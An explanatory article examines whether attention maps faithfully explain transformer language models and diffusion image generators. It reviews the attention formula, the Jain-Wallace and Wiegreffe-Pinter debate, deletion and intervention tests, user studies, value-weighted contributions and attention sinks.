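# Attention maps and causal analysis as explanations of transformer and diffusion models

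## What is an attention map, and what would it take for one to explain a model?

An attention map is a picture of attention weights, which are numbers that a transformer computes while it processes an input. Transformers are the neural networks behind chatbots and most current image generators. A transformer splits its input into pieces and repeatedly updates a vector (a list of numbers) for each piece, partly by mixing in information from the other pieces. The attention weights are the shares, each between 0 and 1, that the pieces contribute to this mix. An attention map can show them by shading some words in a sentence darker than others, or by highlighting the region of a generated picture that drew most on the word "cat".

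An attention map may not explain why a model produced its output. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and mentioned readable attention only as a possible "side benefit". Cole and Grierson (2025), in *Attention of a Kiss*, describe a tool they built to extract the maps from a video generator. They write that people study attention maps because they are among the few parts of the computation a human can read, not because attention matters most. Explaining an output means identifying what caused it, so researchers now also check maps by changing something inside the network and measuring the effect.

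### From tokens to weights

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. An attention layer then multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get three new ones: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much one position draws on another. Values are the material that moves. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d standing for the length of a key, the whole operation is

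Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of a query and a key. The score is their dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Dot products tend to grow with the number of entries in the vectors, and dividing by √d cancels that growth. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for that query, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

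In a made-up example with d = 4, the query at "slept" in the sentence "The cat slept" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0, 2) |
| slept | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output at "slept" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.090 × (1, 0) + 0.665 × (0, 2) + 0.245 × (2, 2) = (0.58, 1.82).

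The attention map for this position consists of the weights 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, and doesn't include the values. If the value at "cat" is changed to (0, 0), the map stays the same but the output falls to (0.58, 0.49). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that which tokens information comes from is completely separable from what information is moved.

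Models that write text also apply a mask. Before the softmax they set the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so a token can draw only on itself and on what came before. (The full map of such a model is therefore a triangle, and the first token always gives itself a weight of 1.)

### What lies outside the map

An attention layer contains several attention heads, each with its own matrices and its own map. In Vaswani and colleagues' translation model, the part that processes the source sentence has six layers of eight heads, so that part alone produces 48 maps for one sentence. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

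The heads feed into what Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. For a single position, one layer of a typical modern language model does this:

x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of all heads)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the other main sublayer. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix. It does this separately at every position, so it has no shares between positions to draw as a map. It is also the larger sublayer. In the original transformer, where the stream has 512 dimensions and the MLP's inner layer has 2,048, the MLP has about 2.1 million weights, compared with 1.05 million for all the attention matrices in the same encoder layer.

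In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write a model's prediction scores as the sum of every head's output, every MLP's output and the original token vector, all multiplied by one last matrix. An attention map covers only one part of what determines each head's output. The terms are also less separate than the sum suggests, because a head in a late layer works on a stream that earlier heads and MLPs have already altered. A weight on "cat" in layer 20 is a weight on whatever has accumulated at that position, which may include a good deal about other words.

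Attention maps are still relevant to an explanation. MLPs work on one position at a time, so only attention heads can carry information from one position to another, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes in a recent restatement of the same scheme. If the word "cat" near the start of a paragraph changed a word at the end, some attention weight was involved. The map shows the connections between positions, but not what information moves along them or how the model processes it at each position.

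### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Image generators add a second complication because the network usually runs many times to make one picture, computing new attention weights each time. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) describes the basic method. In training, the network receives a real image mixed with a random amount of noise and learns to predict the noise. Generation starts from pure noise. At each of 1,000 denoising steps, the network predicts the noise, and a formula subtracts a scaled portion of that prediction and adds a little fresh noise. Newer models often need far fewer steps. FLUX.1, an image generator from the company Black Forest Labs, predicts a direction along a straight line from noise to image. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reports that its fastest version can generate an image in a single step.

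*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind the Stable Diffusion models. Its denoising network works on a compressed version of the image. The network is a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then expands it again. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and cross-attention layers feed those vectors into the U-Net. These layers use the formula above, except that the queries come from image positions and the keys and values come from the prompt. Each image position therefore has a row of weights over the prompt's tokens. The map for "cat" is the "cat" weight from each row, arranged as a grid. The weights add up to 1 across the words, not across the image, so a bright patch means that "cat" outweighed the other words there.

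Diffusion transformers replace the U-Net, and many of them also drop separate cross-attention. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) uses joint attention, which combines the text tokens and image patches into one sequence for the attention operation but keeps separate learned weights for text and image. Information flows both ways, so the prompt's vectors change from layer to layer as they incorporate information from the image. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) treats this design as the norm for modern generators.

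According to *ReFlex* (2025), FLUX.1 has 19 blocks with separate text and image streams, followed by 38 that process both with shared weights. All of these blocks use joint attention. One image token covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 image tokens, and the prompt can add up to 512 more. With a prompt of that length, a single head computes about 21 million attention weights. *EDiT* (2025) divides such a grid of weights into four parts: image to image, image to text, text to image, and text to text. The part in which image patches draw on prompt tokens is the closest to a U-Net's cross-attention map, and it contains about a tenth of the weights.

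*DifFRACT* (2026) describes how text and image interact only in the joint attention step in the 19 blocks with separate streams, so the attention weights there are worth examining. But the prompt also affects the image by another route. Greenberg found that FLUX.1 compresses the whole prompt into one extra vector, combines it with the step number, and uses the result to rescale and shift activations (the network's internal values) throughout the transformer. Attention maps don't show this, and they also leave out most of the arithmetic. For one of the shared-weight blocks, *Token Pruning for In-Context Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) counts about 1,241 billion operations in the attention core and 3,505 billion in the linear layers around it. Operation counts are a poor measure of influence, but they give an idea of how much of the computation the maps omit.

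### What people draw when they draw a map

"The attention map for 'cat'" can refer to many different maps. Cole and Grierson worked with Wan 2.1, a video model whose smaller version has 30 layers with 12 cross-attention heads each. That makes 360 maps for every prompt token at each denoising step, or 5,400 per token over the 15 steps they ran. Their tool first shows an average over all heads and layers at each step. This is a sensible default because 5,400 clips are too many to look through, but it can combine heads with different patterns into a map that matches none of them. When they looked at the heads individually, some concentrated on the main object, others followed the background, and many stayed flat.

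Resolution is another easily missed choice. Cole and Grierson enlarge each map eightfold in space and fourfold in time to fit the finished video, so a map can look more detailed than the weights behind it. A U-Net computes cross-attention at several resolutions, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, so anyone averaging maps across layers must first enlarge the coarse ones to match the fine ones.

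Cross-attention maps can also differ in direction. In a U-Net, image patches are the queries and prompt tokens are the keys, so the map for "cat" shows how much each patch draws on "cat". *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) defines a raw cross-attention map for diffusion transformers such as FLUX that reverses these roles. This map shows which patches the token position of "cat" draws on, with weights that add up to 1 over the image. Both are called cross-attention maps, and they can look alike.

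### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the choices are all stated and the map for "cat" covers the cat. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, would call the map plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and it can have either property without the other. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

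They also use a thought experiment to show why user studies cannot settle whether a map explains a model. In it, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Asking people to rate a map doesn't settle the question either, because they would already need to know how the model worked, and then they would not need the map.

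Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, then testing that claim, for instance by erasing the highest-ranked words and checking whether the decision changes. This test assumes that each word contributes independently of the rest, an assumption they do not endorse. They expect no explanation to pass every test, since any explanation simplifies, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness on particular tasks and inputs rather than a yes or no. That seems right for attention maps too, though it leaves open what a given map is a claim about.

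A reader may want to know which positions the model drew on, what affected the output, or how that effect reached the output. For one head, in one layer, at one step, an attention map shows exactly which positions the model drew on, because its numbers are the ones the model used.

It is harder to tell what affected the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) show a scathing film review in which the word "waste" gets the most attention. They doubt that the attention weight is enough to show that "waste" produced the negative verdict, tempting as that conclusion is, and their doubts opened a long dispute. The weights record a single run of the model. Saying that a word made a difference means comparing that run with another in which the word, or something downstream of it, was different.

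The route matters because the same effect can arise by several routes. Suppose the prompt is "a red car by the sea" and FLUX generates a red car. The car's patches may have taken the colour directly from the token "red". Alternatively, the text encoder may have blended "red" into the vector for "car" before the first denoising step, in which case the map for "red" could be dark over the car even though that word made it red. The colour may also have come through the vector that summarises the whole prompt. Telling these routes apart requires blocking one while leaving the others open, and the causal framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives exact definitions for doing so.

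## Do attention weights show why a language model gave its output?

Attention weights give a rough indication of what influenced a language model's output, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough to count as an explanation. Jain and Wallace, who started the debate, studied small text classifiers and question-answering models, none of which were transformers.

### Two tests on recurrent networks

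Most of Jain and Wallace's models used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector called a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer gave each hidden state a weight and passed the weighted sum to an output layer, so each prediction had one attention map. They reasoned that if this map explained the prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

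The first test compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output when one word is deleted. Gradient importance is how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The test compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

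The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure. Ranges cover the classes or subtasks of a dataset.

| Dataset and task | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST: sentiment of single sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB: sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Tweets: adverse drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
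| 20 Newsgroups: baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News: world or business | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hospital notes: diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital notes: type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN: questions about news stories | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI: questions about short stories | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
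| SNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

The last column is for a much simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its attention weights match the gradients far better, which suggests that the LSTM causes the mismatch. An LSTM's hidden state at the word "waste" can contain information from the whole review, but the map shows all of that state's weight on "waste".

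One objection is that a long text has many unimportant words, and their more or less random order lowers τ. Jain and Wallace answered that this noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. But those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. They left open the possibility that attention correctly identifies the few most important words and misranks only the rest.

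The second test changed the weights but left the hidden states alone. For the film review with the word "waste", the model gave a score of 0.01, which is strongly negative. Shuffling the weights among the words 100 times changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace then searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the change in output within 0.01 (or 0.05 for question answering). For this review, the adversarial weights put the attention on the word "was" and the score was still 0.01, so a reader shown this map would explain the same score differently.

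For many examples in every dataset, very different attention weights gave the same prediction. Such weights were hard to find, however, when the model judged that a hospital note described a diabetic patient, and shuffling the weights in those cases changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few highly specific words reveal the diagnosis, so the prediction depends on the model attending to them.

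### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but criticized the second test. The search had changed the weights independently of the part of the network that computes them, and it had chosen new weights separately for every text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one number, which makes its success unsurprising. Jain and Wallace also had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights by itself, a limitation they had partly conceded.

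Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. They compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both datasets, since attention can hardly explain the predictions of a model that does nearly as well without it. This removes some of the most striking evidence in the original paper, because 20 Newsgroups had the lowest correlations. Attention did matter on the diabetes notes, where the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

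They also retrained the models from eight random starting points. The attention maps for notes without diabetes varied a good deal between runs, so a very different map for one of those notes isn't remarkable. The maps for SST were much more stable.

Next they trained whole adversarial models, with one set of parameters that had to work for every text. The training loss for each text was

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

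Here ŷₐ and ŷ_b are the predictions of the adversary and the original model, and αₐ and α_b are their attention weights. Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far apart the predictions are, and Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) does the same for the weights. λ sets how strongly training rewards the adversary for attention weights that differ from the original model's. The results are reported as Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap.

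On IMDB, one of these trained adversaries reached an average divergence of 0.405 with an F1 score of 0.906, as good as the original. Another reached 0.691, almost the maximum, and scored 0.888. On the diabetes notes, a divergence that high cut the score to 0.645. For a given change in attention, the trained adversaries generally lost more accuracy than the text-by-text search did. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the search had put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread noticeable weight over several.

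In the last experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the attention weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They built a simple network that processes each word in isolation and combines the results using a fixed set of weights, then trained it with weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
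| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights do pick out informative words. It did poorly with the adversary's weights except on anaemia, where those weights had stayed closer to the original ones. This is good evidence that trained attention isn't arbitrary, but weaker evidence about why the LSTM made its predictions, because a word can be informative about the right answer even if the LSTM didn't rely on it.

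In recurrent models, attention agrees only weakly with other importance measures, and Wiegreffe and Pinter never disputed this. The claim that very different attention weights can give the same predictions holds in a weaker form that depends on the dataset. Neither implies the broader conclusion that attention weights provide no meaningful explanation.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

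Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the inputs to the attention layer, rather than of the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. The rescaling kept the combined vector from shrinking to sizes that did not occur in training.

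The first test removed a single attention weight. Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, as it should if weights reflect importance. But in 84% to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision, even though the models mostly pooled ten or fewer sentences and each might be expected to matter. Redundancy is probably part of the reason. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough.

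Then they removed weights one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision changed. A better ranking changes the decision with fewer removals. Ranking by attention worked better than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually worked better still. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Even with the better rankings, they often had to remove a large share of the weights, and a list of hundreds of words doesn't explain much about a decision.

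The results also depended on the encoder. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with one that mixes only neighbouring words, decisions changed sooner. With no encoder, they changed much sooner, and ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradients, or better. This fits the suspicion that recurrent networks spread the evidence over many positions before the attention layer.

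### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

It is unclear what these results imply for a modern language model. In the classifiers, the LSTM had already moved information between words, and a single attention layer only pooled its outputs. In a transformer, attention moves the information between words, through dozens of layers with many heads each. Changing one head's weights may do very little, because the residual stream and the other heads still carry the information. Changing every head's weights could have a much larger effect than changing the attention weights did in the 2019 classifiers. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention and self-attention, in which the positions of a text attend to one another, might behave differently.

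The mixing problem carries over to the later layers of a transformer. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) compared each token's vector at successive depths with its original embedding, the vector it starts with. By the middle layers, the two pointed in substantially different directions. They take this to mean that the vector no longer represents its token. That may go too far, because a vector can change direction and still contain information about the word it started from. But the finding gives reason to doubt that a line between two words in a late layer's attention map shows a relation between those words.

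Whether attention weights explain an output also depends on the task. Most of the examples in *Attention is not Explanation* involve classifying a single text. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) argues that attention in such tasks works like a gate that lets through words relevant to any of the possible answers. For each kind of task, the 2019 paper includes a manual check of 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. Most single-text predictions stayed correct after the shuffle, but in tasks with a pair of texts, such as a passage and a question, the weights did reflect the reasoning behind the answer. The correlations in the first table don't fit this pattern neatly, because the question-answering tasks have some of the lowest values. The shuffling results fit better, since Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that predictions on CNN questions were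 much harder to preserve under random weights.

A language model chooses its next token from tens of thousands, whereas a classifier chooses among a few labels. Almost any disturbance might change the language model's choice, so we learn little from a changed choice. Tests on generative models usually measure the probability of a particular output instead.

### Tests on generative models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether attention weights can be used to find the important words better than chance. They averaged the weights over all heads and layers, kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attention-based set beat, so 50% is no better than chance.

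The tests covered seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four classification tasks. Of the 28 combinations, 16 had a win rate above 60% and four were below 50%. The highest was 94.9%, for Qwen 2.5 on long film reviews. Gradients did worse, with win rates below 50% in 14 combinations. That matters for the older debate, in which disagreement with gradients counted as evidence against attention. Jain and Wallace had themselves warned against treating gradients as ground truth.

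The win rates depend heavily on the details of the test. For Llama 3.2 on a sentence-pair task, the win rate was 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words and 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other texts. For GPT-2 on short reviews, it ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% depending on how the prompt was worded. A single figure for how faithful attention is in language models would leave out most of this variation.

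Averaging over heads may contribute to the problem. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Phi-3.5-mini lists the distances of three field goals described in a report of an American football match. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to the three distances, "27", "21" and "25", while two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

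Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. The score for a source s, such as a sentence in the prompt, is

score(s) = Σ θ(layer, head) × A(layer, head, s)

where A is the attention that a head gives to the source while the model writes its response, and θ is a learned coefficient for that head. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete random sets of sources from training examples and record how the probability of the response changes. They then fit the coefficients so that the scores predict those changes. A new example needs no deletions, because the model has already computed its attention weights.

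They tested the scores on two tasks: tracing a response back to documents in the prompt, and tracing an answer back to the model's own written reasoning. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many deletions for every example, with far less computation, even where the plain average was quite inaccurate. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images, using 1,152 attention values for each pair of a text span and an image region. Attention weights evidently contain information about influence, but deletions were needed to find out which heads to rely on. The resulting scores predict the effect of removing a source but don't show how the model used it.

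The researchers in these studies changed the input, whereas Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention weights. They tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model hold on to context because of the attention they receive. In every head and layer of four models, they added a constant to the attention scores of those tokens before the softmax. A constant of 2 multiplies a token's exponential by about 7.4 before the rescaling. At a distance of five tokens, the average attention to the boosted tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 (16%) in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 (24%) in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which are fairly modest increases in absolute terms.

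None of the models showed a clear overall improvement in using context, although they should have improved if the attention itself made these tokens helpful. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant improvement. OPT improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones, for a net effect near zero. The larger LLaMA got worse, though only two random seeds support that result. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive". They suggest that these tokens help through the information stored in their hidden states, not through how much attention those states receive.

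The conclusion may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The paper checks whether attention shifted at only one distance, five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens. It also reports the effects as percentage points of "degradation", which it defines as the fall in attention with distance, and describes no separate measure of the models' predictions for this experiment. It is therefore unclear how much can be inferred from the null results about the models' behaviour.

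In a second experiment, which did measure behaviour, Dangal and Shakya gave the models four facts about people with invented names and checked whether the correct name outranked the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, GPT-2 succeeded in 10% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and OPT-1.3B in 84%. Between 5 and 80 tokens, attention fell by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in LLaMA and 82% in OPT, so the model that lost the least attention retrieved best. This contradicts their claim that the gap between LLaMA and OPT is the opposite of what the attention curves predict. But it doesn't establish a link between attention and retrieval, because there were only three models and one was a tenth the size of the others. Better evidence for their view is that LLaMA and OPT both did better at longer distances, where attention is lower, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

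Abdelhalim and colleagues set out to study how models represent abstraction using attention maps, for instance through the attention between "Labradoodle" and "dog". As a check, they shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions, or added noise to the attention scores, and the maps still appeared to show linguistic structure. They report no figures for how strong that impression was, so the result is only a warning. But if a map looks just as meaningful after the input is scrambled, its appearance is not evidence that the model represents the relation between the words.

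### What people get from the maps

Even a map that is wrong about the mechanism could help someone use a model, and a few studies have tested this. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) makes the most sweeping claim. Akula and Zhu divided 180 people into nine groups and showed them an image classifier's predictions for photographs of birds. One group got no explanations, and each of the others got a different kind. The participants then predicted which images the classifier would get right and which it would get wrong. Their reliance score combined justified trust, meaning correct expectations of success, with justified mistrust, meaning correct expectations of failure.

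In the five groups that saw heat maps, trust and reliance did not differ significantly from those in the group with no explanation. Explanations that named concepts important to the classifier, such as stripes for a zebra, did help, and so did explanations that showed what changes to the image would lead to a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the usefulness of the heat maps at 1.5 to 2.1 and that of the three other methods at 6.1 to 7.4.

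Despite the study's title, none of its maps show attention weights. The classifier was VGG-16, a convolutional network without an attention layer of the kind discussed here, and the maps came from techniques such as Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find influential regions. The study is evidence that highlighting alone may not help people predict a model's mistakes, but it provides no direct evidence about attention in language models.

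*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) used real attention weights from the last layer of the transformer XLNet, averaged over its heads. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study while the system highlighted words in the abstracts. After each article, they rated the highlights and the model's predicted probability from 1 to 5. The reported average ratings were above 4 for the probability and ranged from about 1.6 to 2.6 for the highlights.

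The experts rated the same weights differently depending on how the map displayed them. For systematic reviews, they gave shaded backgrounds an average of 2.58 and bars under the words 1.75, although bars show the values more precisely. Five people is a small sample, and helpfulness ratings don't measure whether anyone made better decisions.

Neither study could have shown whether the maps were faithful, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether faithfulness was linked to agreement with human reasons. For three models on a sentence-pair task, they compared the words the attribution methods selected with the words people had marked as the reasons for the answer. The overlap had almost no correlation with the win rates (absolute correlation below 0.04). With about 400 examples per model, they couldn't rule out a weak link, but agreement with human reasons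 was a poor substitute for testing the model.

### What each side meant by "explanation"

Jain and Wallace wanted to know whether the highlighted words were responsible for the prediction. If an explanation must show that, a second map that fits the same prediction is a serious problem, because "waste" and "was" can't both be the main reason for the verdict. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that people offer attention as *an* explanation, not the only one. They noted that some writers call any plausible account of a decision an "explanation", much as people give sensible reasons for their past actions without knowing what went on in their brains. A second account doesn't refute an explanation of that kind. They also accepted that asking for a unique map makes sense under Jain and Wallace's stricter meaning, which is why they trained proper adversaries.

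Some of the dispute is therefore about what "explanation" means. A map that satisfies someone who wants a plausible summary of the text may be useless to an engineer trying to find out why the model failed. But under any definition, attention ranked words differently from deletion in the recurrent models, and the win rates in newer models range from excellent to worse than chance.

More recent definitions tie faithfulness to interventions. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), an explanation is faithful if removing the components it identifies as important makes the model perform proportionally worse. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that the scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and that the model was trained to handle the altered states those interventions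 create. The second condition covers much of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to shuffled weights, which the original models had never learned to work with. Under the first condition, attention can be faithful for one kind of intervention but not another. For example, AT2's scores can predict well what happens when a sentence is removed from the prompt without showing what each head took from that sentence.

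## Why can a token receive much attention and have little influence?

A token can receive much attention and have little influence because its attention weight only partly determines what reaches the output. An attention head multiplies the weight by the token's value vector, which may be very short. The vector may also hold information from other tokens, or later parts of the network may not use it. Some tokens attract attention mainly because a head's weights have to add up to 1.

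### Weight times value

Before a head's output joins the residual stream, an output matrix projects the value vectors to the size of the stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure what position j contributes to position i as

contribution(j → i) = ‖ Σₕ αₕ(i, j) · fₕ(xⱼ) ‖, where fₕ(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here αₕ(i, j) is the attention weight in head h, and xⱼ is the vector at position j. W_V and b_V turn that vector into a value, and W_O is the output matrix. Each head has its own W_V, b_V and W_O. The double bars denote the length of the vector summed over heads.

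Suppose a single head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their projected values have lengths 0.1 and 5. The first token adds a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the head's output, and the second adds one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second token's contribution is more than five times as large, although it receives only a ninth as much attention.

Kobayashi and colleagues looked for this pattern in BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads give large weights to the special token that separates two passages, although changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. The projected values explain why, because the heads that attended most to the separator tended to take short vectors from it. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was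 −0.69 for the separator, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also took shorter vectors from common words than from rare ones, which an attention map doesn't show.

They then used a German-to-English translation model to match each English word with its German source, and compared the matches with human ones. In the best layer, choosing the source word with the largest contribution instead of the largest weight cut the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. Two standard word-alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

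A long vector can still have little influence on the output. The vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have length 3, but they cancel when a head adds them. A long vector can also point in a direction that no later layer uses.

### Mixing between positions

Even a large contribution from a position may have little to do with the word originally there. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For example, the verb after "the key to the cabinets" should agree with "key". They measured each word's importance by replacing the word with an unknown-word token and recording the change in the probability of the right answer. They compared these scores with the attention weights of the classification token, a special token whose final vector goes to the classifier.

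In the first layer, where each vector still represents one word, the rank correlation was 0.69. In the other five layers it ranged from −0.11 to 0.29. The weights in those layers were nearly uniform, possibly because the vectors had come to hold similar information. In layer 5, attention to the position of "cabinets" could be bringing in information about "key".

### Routes around attention

The residual stream carries each position's own vector forward without applying an attention weight to it. If that vector has length 20 and the heads together add one of length 1, a token with an attention weight of 0.9 still contributes to only a small change. The MLP then processes the sum and may strengthen or cancel what the heads added.

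*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) cites earlier experiments in which transformers did surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns in place of learned ones, and takes this as a sign that much of a transformer's predictive power lies in the values and the later layers. If so, a map can accurately record the attention weights and still leave out most of what separates a right answer from a wrong one.

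### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must sum to 1, even when no position holds useful information. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian et al., 2023) calls the tokens that receive the surplus weight "attention sinks". In Llama-2-7B, heads in every layer after the first two attend heavily to the first token, whatever that token is.

Xiao and colleagues tried to run language models on endless text by storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. They measured perplexity, which is 1 for perfect predictions and rises as predictions get worse. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it stored only the last 1,024 tokens of a book. Storing the first four tokens and the last 1,020 instead lowered it to 5.40, and replacing those first four with line breaks gave 5.60.

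The content of the first tokens hardly matters, but the model fails without them. If a sink holds 0.9 of a head's attention, removing it multiplies every other weight by ten. Whether a sink seems to have little influence therefore depends on the test. Removing its key and value would make it look indispensable, but replacing the word with another would make it look irrelevant.

Softmax seems to be part of the cause, because it forces attention weights to add up to 1. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks did not form in models of up to 1 billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without normalization, which removes this constraint. It also reports that a sink in softmax models mostly stores extra attention and may add nothing to the values. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that sinks are useful because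 they prevent over-mixing, in which repeated attention makes the vectors at different positions too similar. The two accounts are compatible, since a head that puts its weight on a token with a short value vector can leave the residual stream almost unchanged.

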